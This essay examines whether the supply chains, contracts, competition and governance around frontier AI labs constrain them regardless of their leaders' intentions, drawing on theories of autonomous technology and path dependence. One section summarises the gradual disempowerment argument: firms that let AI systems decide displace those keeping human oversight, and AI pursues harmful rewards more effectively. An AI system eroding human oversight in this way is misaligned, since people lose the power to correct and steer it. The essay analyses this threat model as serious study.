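# Whether AI Development Pipelines Constrain Labs Regardless of Their Intentions

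## How a frontier model is made, and who decides what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. A small number of companies, called labs, train these models. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and several Chinese firms. The pipeline is the chain of factories, data centres, data, training runs, tests, sales and finance that runs from the design of a chip to a customer's bill. Other companies and states control much of it. If a lab's leaders sincerely wanted to build their models differently, or more slowly, what in the pipeline would stop them?

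Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and on the societies that govern it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds some truth in this but adds that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's hand. To judge between the two views, one has to know which choices are a lab's to make.

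Anthropic is the easiest lab to follow through the chain because its prospectus is public. It filed the *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which American companies must publish before they sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, and trading in its shares began on 19 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially. Companies describe at length what might go wrong in a prospectus, because investors can sue over a risk that was left out. The filing is therefore better evidence of who could harm Anthropic than of how often such harm occurs.

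### From chip order to customer

Building a model starts with compute, the processing capacity a lab uses to train and run it. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Google designs its own equivalent, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. Anthropic uses chips from all four companies and has written software that sends each job to the chip that suits it, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told reporters that moving between chip families is still difficult, especially for training, and that only the biggest AI companies can afford it. Labs mostly choose from the available designs, though OpenAI has announced plans to use its own chips.

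Designing chips and manufacturing them are separate businesses. Most of the world's most advanced manufacturing capacity is in Taiwan, chiefly at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), as Anthropic told investors in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. When TSMC cannot meet demand, as has happened, its managers in effect decide which customers wait. Governments can also change who gets chips through tariffs, trade restrictions or, at worst, a blockade.

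Finished chips go into data centres, which also need land, electricity and cooling. Anthropic rents most of its capacity from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 it has also rented from SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. It has begun to set up data centres under its own name, but *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that partners will secure the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay rent. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so it commits to an amount of compute before anyone knows what the resulting model will be able to do.

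The next step is collecting and preparing data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, developers and hired data workers collect examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The lab chooses the mixture, but the platforms that hold the material and the lawmakers who regulate its use affect what it can choose from.

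Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model works through billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict them. When it predicts wrongly, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. These weights store what the model has learned. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

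Researchers track a training run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. If the loss is *L*, measured in natural logarithms per token (a word or a piece of one), the perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. The lab alone decides when to start a run and how large to make it, within the compute it has secured.

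Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on selected examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may be based on the preferences of human raters or on an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. During post-training, the lab decides how the model should behave, and Kaplan says the model learns to solve science problems, write code and be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

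The balance between the two stages has shifted. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures that barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from this that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. These proportions are rough, because the figures rest on a small sample of text and a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort them. Still, a lab can evidently produce a much better model without a new pretraining run, so leaders who wanted to slow down would have to decide more than when to start the next one.

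Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described such risk management as largely voluntary, with a few legal regimes beginning to require parts of it. After testing, the lab judges whether the model is safe enough to release. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned investors that it cannot guarantee its safeguards are adequate.

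A lab may keep a model for its own staff, in which case outsiders often learn little about it. It may sell access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on machines it controls. Or it may publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot take it back. Publishing the weights is the lab's own decision, but people outside the lab then make many of the later decisions about the model.

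Anthropic charges customers mainly by usage. Many buy through a cloud company, which bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In 2025 the fee was about 16 cents on the dollar, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue that year, and many of the largest customers can leave at short notice because they have no long-term contract.

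A lab pays for its next chip order with revenue and money from investors and lenders. It spends most of its compute budget on work that today's customers do not directly buy, expecting later sales to cover it. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took about two thirds or more of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while serving paying customers took at most 27% and free access to Claude at most about 7%.

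| Stage | What someone has to decide | Who decides | Who else can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Which chips exist and what they cost | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Labs big enough to switch or to design their own |
| Fabrication | Whose chips come first | TSMC | Governments, through trade rules |
| Data centre | Where to build and who gets the capacity | Cloud companies and other landlords | Governments and power suppliers; labs, through advance orders |
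| Data collection | What the model learns from | The lab | Platforms; lawmakers |
| Pretraining | Size and start of the run | The lab | Suppliers of compute |
| Post-training | Which behaviour to reward | The lab | Human raters |
| Testing | Which tests to run and what counts as a pass | The lab | Governments, where the law requires tests |
| Release | When, to whom, and whether to publish the weights | The lab | Governments; cloud companies that resell the model |
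| Revenue | Which model to buy and how much to use it | Customers | Cloud companies; rivals, through price and quality |
| Next chip order | How much to buy, and from whom | The lab | Investors, lenders and suppliers |

The lab's own decisions come in the middle of the process. Before data collection and after release, the lab depends on what other companies are willing to sell it or buy from it.

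### Suppliers that are also rivals

Several of those other companies train models themselves. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud capacity, resells Claude, owns shares in Anthropic and buys its products, while Google DeepMind competes with it. Amazon and Microsoft also combine these roles. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". According to figures in Hindustan Times, Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds roughly 9% of the company.

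A cloud supplier that also offers its own models can influence a rival developer in ways an ordinary supplier can't. It could reserve scarce capacity for its own models or give them better placement in its cloud marketplace. It can also learn much about the rival's plans from what the rival orders. Anthropic lists all three as risks, not as things that have happened.

In a newer case, SpaceX earns more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with its Grok models, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Google designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, yet it pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for access to some 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. OpenAI may soon rely on a competitor's hardware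 too, since a source told Bloomberg that it intends to buy Google's chips, though the terms are not yet public.

TSMC's position is simpler because it makes chips for the industry and has no frontier model of its own to favour. Nvidia also deals with the labs mainly as customers.

Meta and the Chinese labs matter to Anthropic mainly as competitors. Meta, like Google, has advertising income to fall back on, whereas Anthropic draws substantially all its revenue from AI. Moonshot, a Chinese lab that publishes its weights, charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. Moonshot has no say in Anthropic's decisions, but its prices and release dates could draw customers away from Anthropic.

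### Who decides inside the lab

Control of Anthropic is divided in an unusually complicated way. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects alongside its shareholders' profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the seven founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares.

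On paper, the suppliers that have put billions into Anthropic cannot outvote its founders. If Amodei and his co-founders wanted a slower schedule, the share structure would give outside investors little power to stop them. But whatever the voting rules, investors could still make that decision more expensive by refusing to put in more money, and lenders could do so by asking for higher interest.

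### Limits and pressures

People who say that the pipeline "constrains" a lab may mean that the lab faces limits, which keep it from doing as much as it would like, or pressures, which leave it worse off if it does less. Limits include a shortage of chips, a power grid with no spare capacity, and laws against using certain data. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. Pressures include a rival about to release a better model and the minimum payments that Anthropic owes its suppliers even for idle capacity.

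A chip shortage helps leaders who want to slow down, while having to pay for unused chips makes every month of delay expensive. One contract can have both effects. The lab can't go faster until the chips arrive, and once they are running, it pays the same amount however fast it works.

Leaders who want to build differently without slowing down also face both a limit and a pressure. Suppose a lab's researchers come to prefer a kind of model that they think is easier to control, but that runs badly on the chips the lab has already ordered. The lack of suitable chips limits the new design, and the lab is under pressure to keep the old one because it must pay for the ordered chips either way.

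The distinction also affects what can count as evidence. A chip shortage that holds back every lab shows only that ambitious companies cannot have everything they want. It does not show that a lab would have to carry on if its leaders wanted to do less. That would require pressures strong enough to keep the lab going even after its leaders had sincerely changed their minds.

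## What it means to call a technology autonomous

Writers have argued about pressures of this kind since the 1950s, usually under the heading of autonomous technology. Hardly anyone in the debate believes that machines have a will of their own, though the phrase suggests it. *Autonomous Technology*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), reviews the earlier arguments and notes that people still steer technology. Winner worried that they can steer attentively and in good faith and still have little effect on where it goes.

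### Efficiency, requirements and changed goals

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the most sweeping account. He wrote about *la technique*, meaning all the methods people have developed for getting results efficiently, in administration and teaching as much as in engineering. Ellul held that technique follows its own law, by which the more efficient of two competing methods wins. In his view, people still make the choice, but they have nothing left to decide because they have already agreed to prefer the more efficient method. In a passage that Winner quotes, Ellul remarks that "a machine could effect the same operation."

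On Winner's reading of Ellul, people give up deciding as methods improve. They treat goals such as health or comfort as settled and put their effort into finding the best means to them. After a while they stop discussing the goals, which become too vague to rule anything out. Ellul still thought that technique could advance only by meeting some human needs, but that this made everything else develop unevenly.

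The weak point in Ellul's law is the word "efficient". Efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and someone has to decide what counts as output. A lab might count all correct answers per dollar of compute, or only those the model reached without cheating. The two measures could favour different training methods, and Ellul's law does not specify which to use.

Ellul answered that people choose their measures to suit the instruments they have. Winner illustrates this with American schools in the 1970s, where many students spent much of their final year practising for computer-scored multiple-choice exams. The exams did not measure writing, and educators worried that writing skills were therefore declining. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing unless the exam required it. This is an anecdote, and it also counts against Ellul's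 view, because the organisation could have added an essay to the exam.

Winner calls this pattern reverse adaptation, meaning that people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. Instead of picking a goal and then looking for a tool, the people who run an existing tool look for a goal that will keep it in use. Winner's example is NASA after the moon landings. The agency had done what the government built it up to do, and it then proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft and missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter. Winner thought the underlying argument for each project was that nobody should break up the team. He saw the same thing in military aircraft, where officials decide that the country needs a new fighter, even though it may not, because the manufacturer needs the contract and the city depends on the manufacturer.

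A technology's requirements accumulate long before anyone's goals change. Under what Winner calls the technological imperative, anyone who adopts a technology must also supply what it needs to work, and then what those things need. A car is of little use without fuel, repair shops and roads. In the Industrial Revolution, textile machines created a demand for steam engines and coal. The machines and engines required iron, and making iron took more coal. The need to transport these goods helped bring about railways and steamships, which required still more iron, although the people who bought spinning machines had not decided to build railways.

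As Winner points out, there is nothing mysterious about this imperative. If you want a result and have chosen a way to get it, you must provide whatever else that method requires. If you stop wanting the result, you can usually stop providing these things too, unless you have already signed contracts to provide them. AI labs often have, because they order compute so far ahead. The imperative constrains a lab most when its obligations last longer than its desire for the result.

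Political scientists who worry about technology have usually asked who governs, and in particular whether experts are taking over from politicians. Winner asks what governs, meaning which requirements any group in charge would have to meet. He hopes to reconcile the two questions, at least in part. He also asks whether replacing the people "in control", or changing their beliefs, would make much difference.

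### Momentum and selection

Winner says that purposes no longer control a technology once it develops beyond a certain level, but this claim does not explain how a technology reaches that level. The historian Thomas Hughes offered an answer based on the growth of electric power networks. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of his 1983 study, stresses that neither the technology itself nor inventors and scientists alone determine how it develops. Social pressures and what the materials allow also shape its course.

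Hughes used the term technological momentum to describe how a system becomes harder to redirect as it grows. While a system is young, investors, engineers and lawmakers can still shape it. Later, people have built careers in it, companies have equipment to pay off, and laws and habits depend on it. Society then does more of the adapting. American cities that grew up after the car are laid out for driving, so even a resident who dislikes cars may need one. Economists attribute part of this effect to increasing returns, where each new user makes a system more worthwhile for the next.

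Momentum is a weaker claim than Ellul's law. People can redirect a technology, as they can a heavy moving object, but they need more force the longer they wait. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, tells engineers that anyone who wants to preside over technological change must master its social, political and economic side as well as the technical one. This advice makes sense only if people can preside over such change. The essay *Momentum* similarly argues that technology depends on our choices, but that people are not free to make whatever they please, and that some of the forces that steer development come from technology itself.

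Some parts of the AI pipeline, such as chip factories and power grids, belong to large, old industries, while others, such as post-training methods, change from year to year. By Hughes's theory, a lab's leaders should find it much easier to change how they train a model's behaviour than what hardware they train it on.

Neither Winner nor Hughes quite explains why a technology's direction should be so hard to change if everyone involved disliked it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in 2015. By then "technological determinism" had become mainly a term of abuse, and Dafoe wanted to rescue what was useful in it. He treated it as a family of claims that differ in strength. Some concern autonomy, or how far technology develops regardless of what people intend. Others concern social shaping, or how far technology changes how people live once they have it. A person can accept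 one kind of claim and doubt the other. For example, cars may have remade cities even if voters could have kept them out.

Dafoe called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Groups of people choose their practices freely, and some choose badly or on principle. But the groups also compete for markets and sometimes for territory. Those whose choices bring wealth and military strength expand, or their neighbours copy them. The rest shrink, give in or disappear. After enough rounds of competition, the surviving practices look as though someone had picked them for the power they confer, although no one did.

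In a hypothetical example, ten groups start at the same size. Nine keep an old practice and grow by 2% a year, while one adopts a new practice and grows by 10%. After 50 years, each of the nine is about 2.7 times its original size, and the tenth is about 117 times its original size. The tenth group's share of the total has risen from 10% to 83%, although nobody in the other nine has changed their mind.

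A technology can follow a fixed course without having a will of its own and without its owners conspiring. Leaders can be entirely free and still have little effect on the overall pattern, because groups that adopt an advantageous practice can replace those that refuse it without persuading anyone. This requires real competition and a practice that gives a real advantage, and it stops if all the competitors are subject to the same enforceable rule.

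### The case for choice

The main opposition comes from social constructivists, who hold that the groups that choose and use a technology give it its form. Hughes partly agreed. The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* recounts how he and the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch urged scholars to see invention and design as "socially constructed", meaning that institutions, politics and culture shape technology and technology also shapes them.

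Pinch and Bijker's best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s, many young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and took courage to ride, while others thought it was dangerous. The two groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, so there was no neutral measure of which design worked best. The lower bicycle with air-filled tyres won once it proved fast as well as safe. Someone who knows which design won can easily overlook the disagreement and conclude that that design was bound to win.

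Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People make choices both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. Those who want to go through the door may also pay others to open it, which fairly describes much AI funding.

Dafoe replies that each side is right at its own scale. Someone who watches a single design team for a year will see arguments, accidents and personal tastes, but across many rival states over centuries, most of these average out and the effects of competition remain. He fits both views into one general theory, in which many variants arise and something selects among them. Constructivist studies describe selection by groups with particular tastes and interests, while Dafoe's own theory describes selection by war and trade.

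Frontier AI falls between these scales. It has only a handful of leading competitors, and the relevant period is a few years. In the example of the ten groups, the fast grower makes up only 14% of the total after five years. AI companies grow far faster than that, so selection could act on them sooner. But because there are so few of them, one founder's convictions or one government's decision could also change the direction of the whole field. The long history of technology is therefore not enough to determine what a lab is able to do in 2026.

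Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, has published an unusually blunt statement of determinism, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). The paper compares civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, and says that any barriers people put in its way will only delay its arrival.

Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power, an obvious counterexample, because coal, oil and gas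 did much the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, they say, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult independently invented the same process. By the same reasoning, one lab's decision to abstain may make little difference to whether a technique appears. Simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about whether people could stop a technology by acting together, since Hall and Héroult both worked in economies with demand for aluminium. The record is also skewed towards inventions that were made, because those that everyone decided against mostly leave no patents or other trace.

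Barnett and colleagues also concede a good deal when they say that restrictions only cause delay, since delay may be all that a lab wants if it is seeking another year to test its models. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, too, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs. A rebuttal on the Cosmos Institute's blog calls their view "technocalvinism" and objects that it excuses people for speeding up harmful technologies. It argues that people have steered technology before and should now look for an AI equivalent of renewable energy.

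### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the logic of competition to society as a whole. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, and gives two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has more reason to keep them educated and productive than one that depends on oil revenue.

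AI could remove that dependence. A firm that insists on strict human oversight may become slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI systems decide, and then lose business to it. Competing states face the same pressure. In the authors' words, people who resist such pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." As firms and states come to need people less, people lose influence over them. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI would pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

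Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the state to keep the economy in check, or on the public to keep the state in check, can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, citizens depend on the government for their living while it no longer depends on their work, so they have less power over it. By the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

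Companies already have a reason to resist some regulation, and states already have a reason to compete in AI research, so none of this requires AI systems to plot against anyone. In effect, this is Dafoe's mechanism applied more widely. It matters for labs because leaders who wanted to change course would probably look to governments and customers for help, and on this account both are under similar pressure.

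Jedlička objects that the argument is still technologically deterministic. Every feedback loop in it makes matters worse. It describes society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but he expects conflict and organised resistance to change society's path. People also act on what they expect. If depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

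The objection is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and work together to stop it, and they answer that the pressures on each system spill over into the others. They also propose countermeasures, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. But they do not estimate how strong opposition would have to be to stop these pressures, so they show that the pressures exist but not how often they overcome opposition.

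### A test and three claims

To apply Winner's question about the people in control to AI labs, we can ask how much the outcome would change if those people had different intentions but the pipeline, including the lab's suppliers, contracts, rivals, customers and laws, stayed the same. The less the outcome changes, the more it depends on the pipeline rather than the lab's leaders. An autonomous constraint is a limit or pressure on the lab that persists when its leaders' intentions change, such as a bill for computers that the lab no longer wants to use.

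The result can depend on which outcome one looks at. If a lab stops training and a rival releases an equivalent model a month later, the lab has completely changed its own conduct but hardly changed which models are available to the world. Arguments from selection are mostly about the second outcome, though a lab's leaders may care about both.

Reverse adaptation complicates this, because the pipeline may influence the intentions themselves. Leaders who have spent years raising money for larger models may come to believe that safety depends on building them. The test concerns what would happen if these leaders changed their minds, not how likely they are to do so.

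People who say the pipeline constrains labs may be making any of three claims. The weak claim is that a lab loses something by departing from the pipeline's course. The middle claim is that no lab can depart alone and still stay solvent and continue building frontier models. The strong claim is that even labs and governments together can't change the course.

An invented lab called Larch earns $1.5 billion a month, pays $1 billion for compute whether or not it uses it, and spends $0.3 billion on everything else. It holds back a finished model for six months of extra testing. Some customers leave, and revenue falls to $1 billion a month, which turns a monthly profit of $0.2 billion into a loss of $0.3 billion. Over the six months, Larch gives up $3 billion in revenue and uses up $1.8 billion of its savings. If it began with $12 billion, it still has more than $10 billion when it releases the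 model, and it carries on as before. The weak claim is true in this case because the delay was expensive, but the middle claim is false because Larch held back alone and could afford to.

Now suppose Larch has only $2 billion in savings and so many customers leave that revenue falls to $0.5 billion a month. It loses $0.8 billion a month and runs out of money after two and a half months. If every other lab would fare just as badly, the middle claim is true. The strong claim may still be false, because if all the labs agree to wait, or governments make them, Larch's customers have no better model to switch to. Revenue stays close to $1.5 billion a month, and Larch gets through the six months at a profit.

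The strong claim is true only if the joint delay would fail too. It could fail even if the labs and governments all kept their word, because a group that never joined the agreement might start from weights that anyone can download, find chips that no government is tracking, and release an equivalent model around the date Larch had first planned.

The strong claim does not imply the middle one. Barnett and colleagues think that a company is free to abstain, but that others will sooner or later build the same thing. If Larch waited six months and stayed in business, the middle claim would be false, but Barnett and colleagues would have no reason to change their minds.

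## Path dependence and lock-in: the theory and the evidence in AI

In Barnett and colleagues' account, development reaches the same outcome whatever happens along the way. Economists who study path dependence describe processes with several possible outcomes, where a small early accident can decide which one occurs and the result is hard to reverse. A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Lock-in is a state in which switching to an alternative costs more than any one party will pay.

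Jedlička counts path dependence and lock-in among the social processes that could make the future of AI branch or reverse, and he thinks writers on gradual disempowerment neglect them. They could also constrain a lab. If the industry settled early on one way of building models and a lab's leaders later preferred another, the available chips, software and staff might all suit the old one. The obvious candidate for this kind of lock-in is the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models.

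### Arthur's model of two technologies

The economist Brian Arthur set out the standard model of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. At first people drive on both sides. Then slightly more happen to keep left, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and this makes keeping left safer for everyone else. Soon everyone keeps left. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and the winning side may not be the better one.

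In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each must adopt technology A or technology B for good. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so an adopter gets more from a technology if more people have adopted it before. Suppose that everyone gets 10 units from the technology they prefer and 5 from the other, plus 0.5 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, the payoffs are:

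| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 0.5*a* | 5 + 0.5*b* |
| Prefers B | 5 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*b* |

Someone who prefers B will still choose A if 5 + 0.5*a* is greater than 10 + 0.5*b*, which simplifies to *a* − *b* > 10. More generally, if a preference is worth *p* and each earlier adopter adds *g*, people choose against their preference once the other technology's lead exceeds *p*/*g*, which here is 5/0.5, or 10. Once A leads by 11, people who prefer B choose A as well, so everybody adopts A and its lead only grows. B would win in the same way if it got 11 ahead.

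Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one. An online summary, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, treats this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler plays until he goes broke or reaches a target sum. If indifferent people follow their own preference, the contest ends when either side leads by 11. Each step is equally likely to go either way, so the expected final lead equals the current one. If A now leads by *x* and will win with probability *q*, then 11*q* − 11(1 − *q*) = *x*, and *q* = (*x* + 11)/22. A starts with a 50% chance of winning, which rises to about 55% with a lead of one and 73% with a lead of five. On average, the contest ends after 121 people have chosen.

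Reversing the result gets more expensive with each new adopter. When A leads by 11, a subsidy of 1 unit is enough to bring people who prefer B back to it. When A leads by 100, it takes more than 45 units per person. Arthur therefore warned that a government trying to keep both technologies in use has very little room for error, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one can drive out the leader.

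The technology that wins in this example is no worse than the other, though half the adopters like it less. Arthur also gave an example in which lock-in is wasteful. The first adopter gets 10 units of benefit from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster as people adopt it and would be better than A once more than 30 people used it. The first person sensibly chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and B never gets enough users to overtake it.

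Lock-in depends on the gains from adoption continuing to rise. If they level off, both technologies can survive. If popularity makes a technology more expensive, as when dam builders run out of good sites for hydroelectric power, adopters split among several technologies. Both effects may apply to AI methods to some extent, since a popular method attracts better software while its users bid against each other for scarce chips. Arthur also assumed that adopters can't delay their choice and that nobody owns either technology.

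### The keyboard and the reactor

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He spent years rearranging the letters to reduce the jamming, and Remington began making the machine in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival inventors had found other ways to avoid jams, and the main row on some of their keyboards held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of non-QWERTY machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

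David attributed this to touch typing, which typists developed on Remington's machines in the late 1880s. Typists' skills had to match employers' machines, so the more people used QWERTY, the easier it became for offices to find typists and for typists to find work. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the similar example of a railway, which benefits from using the same track gauge as its neighbours. Typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted.

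David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that the world had settled on the wrong keyboard. The Navy had retrained typists on a layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, and their gain in speed supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, describes how they found the Navy report in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

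In the Navy's main test, 14 typists trained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours and increased their speed by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists retrained on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. According to a later researcher, Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment himself.

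This discredits the ten-day figure, but QWERTY still reflects a problem with typebars that no longer exists. Kay (2013) argues in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient for the needs of their time. That may well be true, but it would explain only why people adopted QWERTY, not why they kept it after those needs had gone. The keyboard is a good example of an early choice that lasted, though not of one that left users worse off.

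Nuclear reactors are a more serious case, because the stakes are higher and engineers had several real alternatives. Light-water reactors are cooled with ordinary water, while other designs use heavy water, gas or liquid metal. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argued that light water came to dominate although people considered it inferior, largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily. The US Navy had wanted it for submarines, so it was years ahead of other designs when electricity companies began ordering reactors.

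The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) gives a different explanation. The government's Atomic Energy Commission tried several reactor designs in experiments and demonstration plants, and light water reactors proved the most economical and reliable. The commission put most of its effort into light water only after the alternatives had failed in a second round of demonstrations.

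These accounts are compatible. By the time of the demonstrations, light water had already benefited from the Navy's money and experience, so the commission was comparing a more developed design with less developed ones. Such a test shows which reactor to order that year, but not which would have been best after equal development. Arthur made this point about petrol and steam cars. A technology that improves with use may be better because it was widely adopted. American electricity companies also bought all their commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975, which left little time for a design that was slower to develop to catch up.

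### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* argues that writers use "path dependence" for three different situations. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists and would take effort to change, but does no harm. For example, someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people knew or could have found out that another path was better and could feasibly have taken it, but didn't.

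Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a failure, because only then was the mistake avoidable. They also think it is rare, because anyone who knows that a neglected technology is better can make money by buying it cheaply and paying the first users to adopt it. They apply this to Arthur's second example, treating A and B as sites that become more attractive as more firms move in. If 100 firms will eventually come, the landlord of the better site can afford to spend up to 2,090 units on attracting them, while the landlord of the worse site can afford only 1,450.

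The history of home video gives them some support. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA brought out a recorder in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. Buyers wanted the longer tapes, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax despite Sony's early lead.

The landlord argument is weaker when nobody owns the better technology. Suppose researchers at Larch, the invented lab that spends $1 billion a month on compute, know of a design that would do the same work as a transformer with 10% less compute. It would save Larch $1.2 billion a year, but developing it to the transformer's standard would cost $2 billion. If Larch could keep the design secret for two years, it would come out $0.4 billion ahead. If rivals copied it after one year and competition then forced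 Larch to pass the savings on to customers, Larch would lose $0.8 billion. So Larch stays with the transformer, even though the new design would save ten labs of its size a total of $12 billion a year.

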